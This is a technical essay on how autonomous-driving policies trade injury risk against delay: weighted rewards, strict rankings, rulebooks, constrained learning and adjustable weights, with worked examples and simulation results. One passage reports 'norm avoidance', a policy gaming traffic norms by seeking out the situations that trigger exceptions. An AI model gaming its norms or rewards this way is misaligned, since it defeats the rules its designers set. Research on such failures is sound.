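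Independence is one of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms for rational choice under risk. The others require that a person can compare any two options, that the comparisons do not run in a circle, and that preferences are continuous. Bowling and colleagues used these axioms to examine the reward hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises their result, a reward that depends only on the current step can represent preferences over policies if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth requires that adding the same step before two outcomes scales the difference in their value by a fixed discount factor.

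Weights can still help a designer find the best policy within a limit. Slowing down 95 per cent of the time and waiting the other 5 per cent causes exactly 1.9 injuries per million passes, with an average delay of 9.8 seconds. This policy ties for first place at w = 58. The training algorithm could raise the weight whenever injuries exceeded the limit and lower it whenever they fell below. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes one method with limits, C-MORL, as algebraically identical to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. The algorithm uses one number for each update, but it has to count injuries separately to adjust the weight.

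### Why a strict ranking breaks the axioms

Someone might want to put avoiding injury strictly above avoiding delay, so that time matters only between options with the same risk of injury. Vamplew and colleagues list this lexicographic order among the preferences that a single number cannot represent. It violates continuity, which requires that if option A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

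Suppose A is driving down an empty street with no risk and no delay, B is waiting two minutes for the street to clear, and C is keeping speed past the vans. Under the strict ranking, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Any mixture of A and C that includes C, however rarely, carries some risk of injury and is therefore worse than B. Without C, only A is left, which is better than B, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as B.

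A weighted sum always has such a mixture. At w = 1,000, keeping speed counts as 10,000 seconds, so a 1.2 per cent chance of it counts as 120 seconds, the same as waiting. A higher weight makes this chance smaller but never zero. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) explains the problem geometrically. A strict ranking must give improvements in the second objective infinitely small weight compared with the first, and no single continuous function of both can do this.

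This means no set of weights can rank every imaginable mixture correctly. But to train a car, designers only need weights that give the highest weighted return to the policy at the top of the strict ranking.

### A single reward that respects the ranking

The strongest result in favor of a single reward comes from researchers who work on multi-objective methods. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) rank several values in strict order of priority. The agent's own task counts as one of these values, called achievement, and cannot rank first. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on the first value, then as well as possible on the second without losing anything on the first, and so on. The researchers prove that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, combining the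 values' rewards with some set of positive weights makes every optimal policy ethical. They call the search for these weights *ethical embedding*.

The proof begins with two objectives, where V₂ has priority over V₁. Let π be a policy that does as well as possible on V₂, and let ρ be one that doesn't. The weight on V₁ is 1, and the weight on V₂ is

w₂ = max of [V₁(ρ) − V₁(π)] / [V₂(π) − V₂(ρ)] + ε

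The maximum is over every starting state and every such ρ, and ε is a small positive number. The numerator is what ρ gains on the lower objective, and the denominator is what it loses on the higher one. If the weight on V₂ is above the largest ratio, no gain on V₁ can outweigh a loss on V₂. Among policies that tie on V₂, the one with the higher V₁ ranks higher because V₁ has a positive weight.

The largest ratio has to be finite, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain in their earlier paper on a single moral value. It is enough to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and a finite problem has only finitely many of these. To extend the proof to three values, the researchers first find weights that combine the lower two into one objective. This leaves two objectives again, and they can repeat the step for any number of values.

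In the van example, π is waiting. Compared with waiting, keeping speed saves 120 seconds and causes 10 injuries, a ratio of 12 seconds per injury. Slowing down saves 116 seconds and causes 2 injuries, a ratio of 58. Crawling saves 100 seconds and causes 1.8 injuries, a ratio of about 56. Any weight above 58 therefore makes the car put injury strictly first.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four actions and three values. The third value has the highest priority, followed by the first and then the second:

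| Action | Rewards for values 1, 2 and 3 | Total with weights (10, 1, 100) | Total with weights (3, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₃ | 4, 3, 8 | 843 | 47 |
| a₂ | 1, −2, 8 | 808 | 33 |
| a₄ | 5, 3, 2 | 253 | 26 |
| a₁ | 5, 4, −1 | −46 | 15 |

Actions a₃ and a₂ tie on the third value with 8 points each, so the first value decides between them, and a₃ wins by 4 to 1. Both sets of weights put all four actions in the correct order. With equal weights, a₃ still wins with a total of 15, but a₂ falls from second place to last with 7, behind the other two actions at 10 and 8. Equal weights would still satisfy the theorem here, because it only requires the correct action to come first.

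### Finding the weights for a small car

The algorithm for finding suitable weights has three steps. It first computes the part of the convex hull that positive weights can reach, with the best policy for each region of weights. It then sorts these policies by the strict ranking and takes the first, π*. Finally, it uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear conditions, to find small weights that make π* win:

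minimise w · V(π*), subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π on this part of the hull

Every weight must be positive, and the weight on the agent's own task stays at 1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for small weights because they assume that ethical rewards cost the designer something. If society changes the order of the values, only the last two steps need to run again.

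They tested the algorithm on a simulated car that moves around a grid at up to two cells per step. Two pedestrians choose at random between crosswalks, and some cells have a bumpy surface. Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. The car earns 14 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. It loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 points of comfort for driving over a bumpy area.

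The relevant part of the hull contained 14 policies. The ethical one scored 6 for achievement and lost nothing on safety or comfort. A policy based only on achievement scored 10, but it lost 20 points on either safety or comfort and 7.5 on the other (the paper is inconsistent about which is which). The algorithm set the weights at 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Q-learning, a basic single-objective method, then learned the ethical policy from the weighted sum.

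Safety has the highest priority but the lowest weight. The weights only had to be large enough to outweigh the time the car could save by driving badly, so they don't show how much each value matters. An auditor who read them as priorities would get the order backwards.

The experiment was also an easy test. The ethical policy loses nothing on safety or comfort, so raising either weight can only make the other policies score worse. Weights of 1, 1 and 1, which simply add the rewards together, would therefore have produced the same policy. In real traffic, no policy that keeps the car moving can reduce the risk of injury to exactly zero, so the weights would matter much more.

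### What it costs to find them

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the computing time on artificial grids with one dimension for each objective. On grids with seven positions in each dimension, the average times for computing the hull were:

| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

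Each extra objective multiplies the number of states by seven, but the computing time grows faster, by a factor of about 25 in the last row. Almost every test with more than seven objectives took over ten hours. Sorting the policies and solving for the weights took about a hundredth of a second even with seven objectives. Vamplew and colleagues note that most multi-objective algorithms are also efficient only with few objectives, and that most studies use two to four.

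The weights can also become very large when two policies are nearly tied on the most important value. Suppose the car had another way to pass the vans, with a delay of 20 seconds and 0.001 injuries per million passes. The strict ranking would still put waiting first, but a weighted sum would favour waiting only if w were above 100/0.001 = 100,000. At that weight, preventing one injury is worth about 28 million hours of delay.

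Such a weight makes learning difficult for much the same reason as the 10-million-point collision penalty. If the value function's estimate is wrong by just 0.001 injuries per million passes, the weighted total changes by 100 seconds, so small errors can hide large differences in delay. With a continuous range of speeds, there may be no suitable weight, because the ratio in the proof has no upper limit if the car can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero and still save a minute compared with waiting.

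The finished car needs only one reward, but the method for finding its weights uses a separate return for each objective. Designers could skip computing the hull and guess a very large weight, but to check that it was large enough, they would still have to compare the injuries and the delay of each policy separately. Smith and colleagues call the choice of relative scales the *objective calibration problem* and consider it unsolved.

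## Ranking objectives by priority

A weighted sum always sets a rate at which the car may trade injury against delay. To avoid choosing that rate, designers can rank the objectives so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. But exact ties almost never happen in traffic, so designers also have to decide how large a difference in risk still counts as a tie. This threshold can change the car's behaviour as much as a weight does.

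At the row of parked vans, a strict ranking with injury first makes the car wait every time, because only waiting causes no injuries. A designer who finds this excessive can set a cap on injuries and let the car take the fastest of the four options within it:

| Rule | Choice | Serious injuries per million passes | Seconds lost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury strictly first | Wait | 0 | 120 |
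| At most 1.9 injuries | Crawl | 1.8 | 20 |
| At most 2 injuries | Slow down | 2 | 4 |
| At most 10 injuries | Keep speed | 10 | 0 |

Lowering the cap from 2 to 1.9 adds 16 seconds to each pass. For a fleet that makes 36.5 million passes a year, this prevents about 7 serious injuries and adds about 162,000 hours of travel. Setting a cap is therefore the same kind of moral choice as setting a weight. A cap also does not reward the car for being safer than required. Under a cap of 10, the car does not slow down, even though a four-second delay would prevent most of the injuries.

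A *tolerance* works like a cap, but it is measured from the best available option instead of from zero. Waiting causes no injuries here, so a tolerance of 2 and a cap of 2 both make the car slow down. On a street where even the safest option causes 5 injuries per million, no option meets a cap of 2, so the designer needs a fallback, such as choosing the safest option. A tolerance of 2 would accept anything up to 7 on that street, which lets the car take the most risk on the streets that are already most dangerous.

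### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns a violation score of zero (full compliance) or more to a whole course of events, including the movements of other road users.

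The choice of score determines which violations count as worse. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h, and one car drives at 50 for 10 seconds while another drives at 65 for 4 seconds. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the first car scores 10 and the second 4. If the score is that time multiplied by the excess speed, the first scores 50 and the second 80. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Under a yes-or-no rule, a car that could no longer avoid hitting someone would score the same whether or not it braked.

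The priorities can be partial, which means that some pairs of rules have no order between them. Course of events x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, some higher-ranked rule exists that x violates less:

for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

For example, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. In the table, 1 marks a violation:

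| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| Cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

For a car approaching an obstacle, Censi and colleagues rank being blocked as the most serious violation and path length as the least serious. They don't rank leaving the lane against passing too close. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and swinging wide is worse than simply crossing the line. The rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross the line, the choice that matters most to someone beside the obstacle, such as a driver kneeling to change a tyre. The car squeezes past if staying in the lane ranks above clearance, and crosses the line if the order is reversed.

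Censi and colleagues think that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the main priorities and that developers should settle the rest. Developers may add an order between two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom. The researchers prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A company could therefore add a comfort rule without weakening a safety rule above it. Developers can merge equal rules into a weighted sum, so weights may still decide trade-offs within a level.

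A ranking can also be ethically wrong. Suppose the car cannot stop before hitting an obstacle, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Applied strictly, that ranking would make the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a light scrape that was its own fault. The ranking limits the company's liability but conflicts with the priority that German law gives to human life. Designers could avoid this conflict by ranking people's safety above avoiding either kind of collision.

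nuTonomy used rulebooks to choose between planned paths, not to train a policy. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that first tries to satisfy every rule and, if it can't, relaxes rules according to their priority. Their method can also grade a drive afterwards. The drive fails if the controller can find another one that violates the ranked rules less.

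### Ruling out actions in stages

A policy can learn to follow a ranking by discarding actions one objective at a time. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early version for city driving from a method called *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*. In Q-learning, the program estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. With several objectives it keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ for each. Starting with the most important objective, it keeps only the actions that come within a tolerance τᵢ of the best remaining one:

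Aᵢ = all actions a in Aᵢ₋₁ with Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ (highest Qᵢ in Aᵢ₋₁) − τᵢ

Suppose the car approaches a main road on which another vehicle has priority. The tolerance is 0.2 for both safety and traffic rules, and the estimates are invented:

| Action | Safety | Traffic rules | Comfort and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0.9 |
| Keep speed | −0.15 | −0.80 | 1.0 |
| Slow down | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.6 |
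| Brake hard | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.1 |

The best safety estimate is −0.02, so the car keeps every action above −0.22 and eliminates only accelerating. Among the other three actions, the best estimate for traffic rules is −0.05, and keeping speed falls too far below it. The car then compares slowing down and braking hard on comfort and speed, and slows down. Keeping speed has the best score for comfort and speed, but the car had already eliminated it for failing to give way.

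Earlier versions of the method used fixed thresholds, which Li and Czarnecki warn can produce arbitrarily bad policies. They instead allow actions whose estimated value is within a set tolerance of the best action's, mainly because a neural network's value estimates are often too inaccurate to compare with a fixed number. This limits the loss at each decision, but losses can add up because the tolerance applies every time. If each decision may add 2 injuries per million compared with the safest choice, ten decisions on one street may add 20. With discounting, the total loss can approach τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. A tolerance of 0.2 with γ = 0.9 would permit a loss of up to 2 points, twice the collision penalty in their reward.

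The car learned to drive in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at a crossing of a major and a minor road. After 30 hours of training, a policy that learned from a weighted sum of the objectives collided in 32.9 per cent of 1,000 test drives and failed to give way in 8.5 per cent. The policy that ranked the objectives collided in 10.9 per cent and failed to give way in 0.9 per cent. Another ranked version, which estimated the danger from each nearby vehicle separately, lowered collisions to 3.6 per cent. Its collision rate was 3.5 per cent on a ring road that was not used in training.

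The experiment was an early sign that ranking could help, but it didn't isolate the effect of ranking. Li and Czarnecki wrote two of the four objectives, valid lane changes and comfort with speed, as fixed rules, so the ranked car had less to learn. They also adjusted the safety tolerance by hand before the test. They tried other weights for the weighted policy without significant improvement, but acknowledged that a good set might exist. Each new set of weights required retraining the policy, whereas they could change the safety tolerance without retraining.

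### Capping expected harm during training

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a cap into the training itself. The policy should maximise one return, such as progress, while the expected total of some cost, C, stays at or below a limit d. A common way to do this adds a multiplier λ, which acts as a weight that the algorithm sets for itself:

maximise V(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d))

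Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it. When the multiplier is zero, harm has no weight in the policy's objective.

At the parked vans, V is minus the delay in seconds and C is the number of serious injuries per million passes. Suppose the limit on C is 1.9, η is 5, and λ starts at 0. The car keeps its speed at first, so C exceeds the limit by 8.1 and λ rises to 40.5. The car then slows down, but C is still 0.1 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.5 a round. Once λ passes 58, the car waits, which brings C to 1.9 below the limit, and λ falls by 9.5. The car then goes back to slowing down for 19 rounds before it waits again.

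Over each cycle of 20 rounds, the car averages exactly 1.9 injuries per million, but neither of the cycle's two policies has that rate on its own. If training stops at an arbitrary point, the finished car will probably slow down everywhere and exceed the injury limit. The earlier mixture of 95 per cent slowing down and 5 per cent waiting would meet the limit exactly. The car never crawls, because the multiplier is still a weight.

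Even a policy that meets the limit can be very dangerous on a particular drive. Suppose a car waits at nine streets out of ten but drives past the vans on the tenth so fast that it causes 20 injuries per million passes there. Its average across the ten streets is 2, which meets a limit of 2, but a woman on the tenth street faces twice the risk she would face from a car that kept its speed. Designers can set separate limits for each street or group of road users, but each limit then needs its own multiplier and still constrains only the average within that street or group.

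Training also has to measure C, which is hard for rare events. Distinguishing a rate of 2 injuries per million passes from 1.9 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 800 million simulated passes. A policy can seem to meet the cap by chance, or because the simulator has too few people stepping out from behind vans.

### How Pr-IQN compares actions

A ranking has a practical weakness when the policy learns its value estimates from experience, because those estimates contain errors. If safety always comes first, a tiny estimated gain in safety, which may not be real, can outweigh a large loss of progress. The car may then stand still. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with Pr-IQN, which combines a ranking of objectives with estimates of the whole range of possible returns.

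The five objectives, from highest to lowest priority, are safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The safety objective covers collisions and leaving the road, and the risk objective rewards keeping a distance from other road users. A neural network combines the camera image and laser scan into one description of the scene and has a separate output, called a *head*, for each objective. The car chooses a target speed and a sideways position in the lane, and a conventional planner computes the path.

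Each head estimates *quantiles* of the return. If the 10 per cent quantile for an action is −5, the return is −5 or lower one time in ten. To compare actions on one objective, Pr-IQN first puts the estimates on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then constructs an ideal by taking the best value at each quantile, whichever action it comes from. An action's score is minus its average distance from this ideal. The following invented estimates are for safety:

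| Action | Bad outcome | Middling outcome | Good outcome | Average distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Slow down | −0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Keep speed | −1.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| *Ideal* | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Keeping speed scores 0.3 lower on safety than slowing down or braking. With a tolerance of 0.2, it is ruled out, and the car can then choose slowing down over braking to make better progress. With a tolerance of 0.4, it remains an option after the safety comparison. If it is also not ruled out on risk or lane keeping, the car may choose it to make better progress.

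The formula that Abouelazm and colleagues use reduces to a comparison of averages, although they present it as a comparison of whole distributions. No action beats the ideal at any quantile, so an action's distance from the ideal is the ideal's average minus the action's average. Subtracting one action's distance from another's cancels the ideal and leaves the difference between the two actions' averages. In the table the averages are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, which again gives a gap of 0.3. The reduction holds if the scaling treats all the quantiles of an objective alike, as the paper's description suggests. An action with outcomes of −3, 0 and 3 would then tie with one whose outcome is always 0, even though the first action's worst case is far more dangerous.

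Another drawback of the scaling is that the tolerance is measured in standard deviations rather than injuries. If a city allowed 2 serious injuries per million passes, engineers would have to measure how the finished policy drives before they could convert that limit into a tolerance such as 0.2 or 0.4.

Pr-IQN filters actions by safety, then filters the remaining ones by the next objective. Under a complete ranking, this is the same kind of filter that Li and Czarnecki used, but Pr-IQN can also handle a partial ranking. If slowing down is better on risk, keeping speed is better on lane keeping, and neither objective ranks above the other, then Pr-IQN can't use a lower objective to choose between the two actions. At least one action always remains, and the car picks at random from those left at the end.

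The filter also changes what the heads learn. An ordinary progress head assumes that the car will take whichever next action is best for progress. Suppose racing through a gap would lead to 10 more points of progress and waiting to 4, but safety rules out racing. With an immediate reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the ordinary training target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which counts on an action the car will never take. Pr-IQN *masks* the target, which means that it considers only surviving actions, and the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6:

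target for objective i = rᵢ + γ × (highest average return on i among the surviving next actions)

### Tests at junctions without traffic lights

Abouelazm and colleagues trained the policies in CARLA at junctions without signals, with random obstacles and traffic. They tested them at three junctions that the policies had not seen. One baseline, IQN, used the same kind of quantile estimates but learned from a weighted sum. Another averaged the five heads instead of ranking them. The results in the heaviest traffic were:

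| Method | Collisions | Left the road | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (IQN) | 53.8% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| Weighted sum, several heads | 48.5% | 1.5% | 49.8% |
| Separate objectives, averaged | 60.4% | 0.4% | 39.1% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.4, masked | 51.2% | 3.2% | 45.5% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2, not masked | 33.5% | 1.3% | 61.2% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2, masked | 35.3% | 0.7% | 63.7% |

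Keeping the objectives separate did not by itself make the car safer. When the car averaged the heads, it collided more often than with the weighted sum, because a gain in progress or comfort could again offset a loss in safety. Ranking the objectives wasn't enough on its own either. With a tolerance of 0.4, Pr-IQN was slightly better than the plain weighted sum and slightly worse than the version with several heads. Most of the improvement came from lowering the tolerance to 0.2, so whoever sets the tolerance strongly influences how many people the car hits.

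Abouelazm and colleagues call the masked version with a tolerance of 0.2 their best configuration. Masking raised the share of successful drives in the two heavier levels of traffic, but the car collided more often with masking at all three levels. In the heaviest traffic, about 4 per cent of the unmasked policy's drives ended without the car arriving, colliding or leaving the road, compared with 0.3 per cent for the masked policy. Masking therefore seems to have made more drives end in either an arrival or a collision. The difference in collisions is small enough to be chance, but the researchers rank safety above progress, and the unmasked version did at least as well on safety.

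When the targets were masked, a partial ranking that left risk and lane keeping unordered worked about as well as the complete ranking, with a collision rate of 34.3 per cent and a success rate of 64.2 per cent. Without masking, the partial ranking's collision rate rose to 45.3 per cent. This increase is better evidence for masking than the results under the complete ranking.

All of these figures come from a simulator, with three training runs per method and three evaluations of each run. The collision rate of the weighted-sum policies varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the masked Pr-IQN. The weighted-sum policies used one set of weights from the team's earlier work, so other weights might have narrowed the gap. A car that crashes on more than a third of its drives is far from safe enough for any road authority to allow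 it in traffic. Even in the lightest traffic tested, the masked policy collided on 17.5 per cent of drives.

### Rules that a car should sometimes break

A ranking lets a car break a rule when a more important one requires it. If the only way to avoid a collision is to cross a double solid line, a car whose rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above obeying road markings will cross the line.

A broken-down van beside a solid line is a harder case, because the car can avoid a collision by stopping behind it. Pr-IQN ranks lane keeping above progress, so following that order strictly would keep the car there until the van was moved. Reversing the order would let the car pass the van, but it would also let the car cross a solid line to overtake a slow tractor. Censi and colleagues' obstacle example suggests splitting progress into two objectives, with avoiding being stuck ranked above lane keeping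 and arriving sooner ranked below it.

Driving into the oncoming lane also adds some risk compared with standing still. If safety comes strictly first, the car will not pass even on an empty road with good visibility. The exception therefore needs a tolerance for risk as well as the right order of rules. The tolerance should be small enough that the car waits when it can't see past the van.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider it cumbersome and often intractable to write out every exception to the rules in advance, because rules can conflict in so many combinations. One such exception would allow a car to use a cycle lane to avoid a crash. Their planner instead scores how far each path violates each rule and compares the scores in order of priority. Among five ways of passing a broken-down vehicle,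 its top choice is a path that leaves the lane, passes without a collision and then returns. It ranks this path above one that makes more progress but never returns to the lane.

Bogdoll and colleagues' *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) also tried to train exceptions into a policy, using a situation-dependent reward based on a rulebook. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, this improved driving in scenarios that required controlled rule exceptions. But the reward was still a single number, so the policy had no separate estimates for the rules it was weighing.

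A correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the car will break a lower-ranked rule when a higher one justifies it. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) simulated a car approaching a traffic jam with a free lane beside it. Their rulebook ranked arriving on time above keeping to the lane, so the car should have changed lanes. A planner that optimised one rule at a time stayed behind the jam in all 15 variants. Another planner, which combined all the rules in one sum and gradually shrank the weights of the lower ones, changed lanes in 14. The first planner stayed behind the jam because optimising the top rules first committed the car to a plan that the lower rules could no longer change.

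### When duties conflict

Traffic law contains duties, permissions, exceptions and definitions, which are hard to express as a list of ranked scores. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) proposed checking actions against such norms with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules. For example, one norm forbids proceeding at a red light, and another permits a right turn on red when it is safe. The program also needs definitions that specify that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

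During training, the policy loses a point on a separate compliance objective whenever the prover can prove that the norms forbid its action. The policy then learns with either a weighted sum or a ranking that puts compliance first. Under the ranking, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because it is the same for every violation. Raising it from 1 point to 100 multiplies all the compliance returns by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

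Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man, a video game in which a character eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The norms forbade eating ghosts, although each one was worth 200 points. An ordinary policy ate 0.85 ghosts per game, and policies trained with the norms ate 0.14. When a supervisor also blocked forbidden moves during play, the number fell to 0.001, and the policy won 86 per cent of its games. Blocking the ordinary policy's forbidden moves also stopped it from eating ghosts, but it won fewer games, down from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent.

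The same could happen to a car if engineers add a safety filter only after training. Neufeld gives the example of a car whose route crosses private land. If the filter stops it at the boundary, it has to turn back, whereas a policy trained with the norm can choose a permitted route from the start. But Pac-Man has far fewer situations than a city street, and the prover relies on a correct description of each one.

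When norms conflict, the logic can give one priority over another. A parent driving a dying child to hospital has a duty to hurry that outweighs the speed limit, so Neufeld's method gives no penalty for speeding. That seems right if the conflict was unavoidable. But a car that follows a bus too closely may have to cross a solid line when the bus brakes. If avoiding a collision overrides the norm against crossing, the car receives no penalty for crossing, although its own driving caused the emergency. Neufeld acknowledges that the method doesn't distinguish unavoidable conflicts from those the driver causes.

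The method also has trouble with duties that apply only after another duty has been broken. Suppose a car must stay in its lane but, if it leaves, must signal. Leaving breaks the first duty with or without a signal, and the method penalizes both cases equally, so it doesn't train the policy to signal, even though signaling would make the drivers behind much safer. Neufeld suggests that larger penalties for more serious violations might help, but that would bring back the problem of setting each penalty's size.

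*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, extends this work by adding advisors that represent different stakeholders and weigh arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. People would otherwise have to write all these arguments by hand, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

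The thesis identifies a further problem, *norm avoidance*, in which a policy learns to game norms much as policies game rewards, for example by exploiting exceptions. If a car may cross a solid line only when its lane is blocked, it could learn to prefer a street where a delivery van is always parked, because the exception lets it overtake the queue there. Designers could penalise the car for seeking out the exception, but they would need to tell a deliberate detour from an ordinary choice of route.

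## Letting people set the trade-offs

An engineer who sets a weight, a cap or a tolerance decides how much risk strangers bear, usually without asking them. Designers can give other people some of these decisions by letting passengers adjust the weights after training, or by training the policy to match people's judgements of example driving.

### One policy with four settings

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a single policy in CARLA that changes its driving style on request. The passenger sets four weights, for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. The policy takes these weights as input, along with the car's motion, the speed limit, the position of the next waypoint and a camera image in which every pixel is labelled, for example as "road" or "vehicle". Ten times a second,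 it adjusts the steering and either accelerates or brakes.

At every step the simulator returns a vector of five rewards:

r = (core, aggressiveness, comfort, speed, efficiency)

The passenger cannot change the core reward, which covers progress, collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane lines and speeding. Aggressiveness rewards hard acceleration and fast turning. Comfort penalises abrupt changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration, and efficiency rewards keeping moving with little throttle. The speed reward is highest at a target speed based on the limit:

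speed reward = 1.75 × (1 − |target speed − actual speed| / target speed)

At the start of each training drive, the program draws the four weights at random so that they add up to 1. The value function learns a separate return for each of the five rewards, and the policy moves towards actions with a high weighted total. Suppose braking gently has an expected return of 8 for comfort and 3 for speed, while maintaining speed has returns of 5 and 7. With weights of 0.8 on comfort and 0.2 on speed, the totals are 7.0 and 5.4, so the car brakes. Swapping the weights gives 4.0 and 6.6, so the car maintains its speed.

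Random weights alone would make training slow, because the policy would learn about only one combination from each drive. But the rewards are recorded separately, so the algorithm can replay a step as if the passenger had chosen other weights. A drive for someone who wanted comfort then also helps train the policy to drive for someone in a hurry. The algorithm also adds a penalty when the estimated returns point in a different direction from the weights, which makes the policy less likely to disregard them.

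Surmann and colleagues varied one weight at a time from 0 to 1 in 480 test drives, and the car's driving changed as intended. More weight on speed made the car faster, more weight on comfort made it slower and smoother, and more weight on aggressiveness increased both acceleration and jerk. In one right turn, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness, and at about 0.9 with all of it on comfort.

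The car drove poorly. On test routes of 300 to 800 metres, in the four simulated towns where it had trained, it completed 57 per cent of the route on average and had a driving score of 42 out of 100. It ignored traffic lights, which the researchers left out of the study. They averaged the collision rates over 540 combinations of weights, so the results do not show whether the car crashed more often on an aggressive setting.

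The fixed core reward doesn't guarantee that every setting is equally safe. A collision subtracts up to 8.5 points, plus an amount that grows with the force of the impact, and the end of the drive subtracts another 5. With all the weight on speed, one second at the target speed earns 17.5 points. If the core reward counts in full, a few seconds of fast driving can offset the penalties for a crash. The car still has an incentive to avoid crashing, because it would lose all later reward, but safety is still one part of a total that the passenger's settings can change.

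### What adjustable weights can cost

A network that has to drive in many different ways may drive worse in all of them. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, measured this for several policies trained by self-play on recorded Waymo scenarios. One followed Gigaflow in taking its reward weights as an input, in this case for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The baseline had no such input. The score is the percentage of drives that reached the goal without a collision:

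| What the policy receives as an extra input | Score | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 99.29% | 1.92% | 0.87% |
| One number for its role | 99.41% | 2.25% | 1.13% |
| One of five learned "skills" | 98.36% | 4.65% | 2.29% |
| How random its actions should be | 98.33% | 5.12% | 2.99% |
| Three reward weights | 94.70% | 4.60% | 4.30% |

With three reward weights, the share of drives that missed the goal or had a collision rose from the baseline's 0.71 per cent to 5.30 per cent. The gap widened on other data. Without further training, the baseline reached the goal without a collision on 97.97 per cent of nuPlan drives, and the adjustable policy on 91.82 per cent. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the figures were 78.03 and 69.44 per cent. These success rates and the reported collision rates can't refer to the same set of drives, because a policy that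 collides on 1.92 per cent of drives could not complete 99.29 per cent of them without a collision. It is therefore safer to compare different policies on one measure than to compare different measures for one policy.

Marvi and colleagues think the score falls because one network has to learn incompatible ways of driving, including some in which collisions hardly matter. The result for the policy with a single role number supports this. In training, half the cars were assigned to confuse their neighbours and earned extra reward when those neighbours became less certain what to do. The reward weights for ordinary driving stayed fixed, and the policy scored slightly higher than the baseline when every car had its normal role in the test. But the policies with skills and adjustable randomness also lost about a point each, so varying the reward weights is not the only cause of lower scores.

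The 4.59-point gap probably does not apply to adjustable cars in general. Each policy trained for about nine hours on one graphics processor, far less than the original Gigaflow policy, which did well on public benchmarks despite its adjustable weights. Also, none of the three weights concerned comfort or pace. A car with a fixed collision penalty that varies only how smoothly it drives might lose far fewer points, but the experiment did not test this.

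### Risk to people who did not choose it

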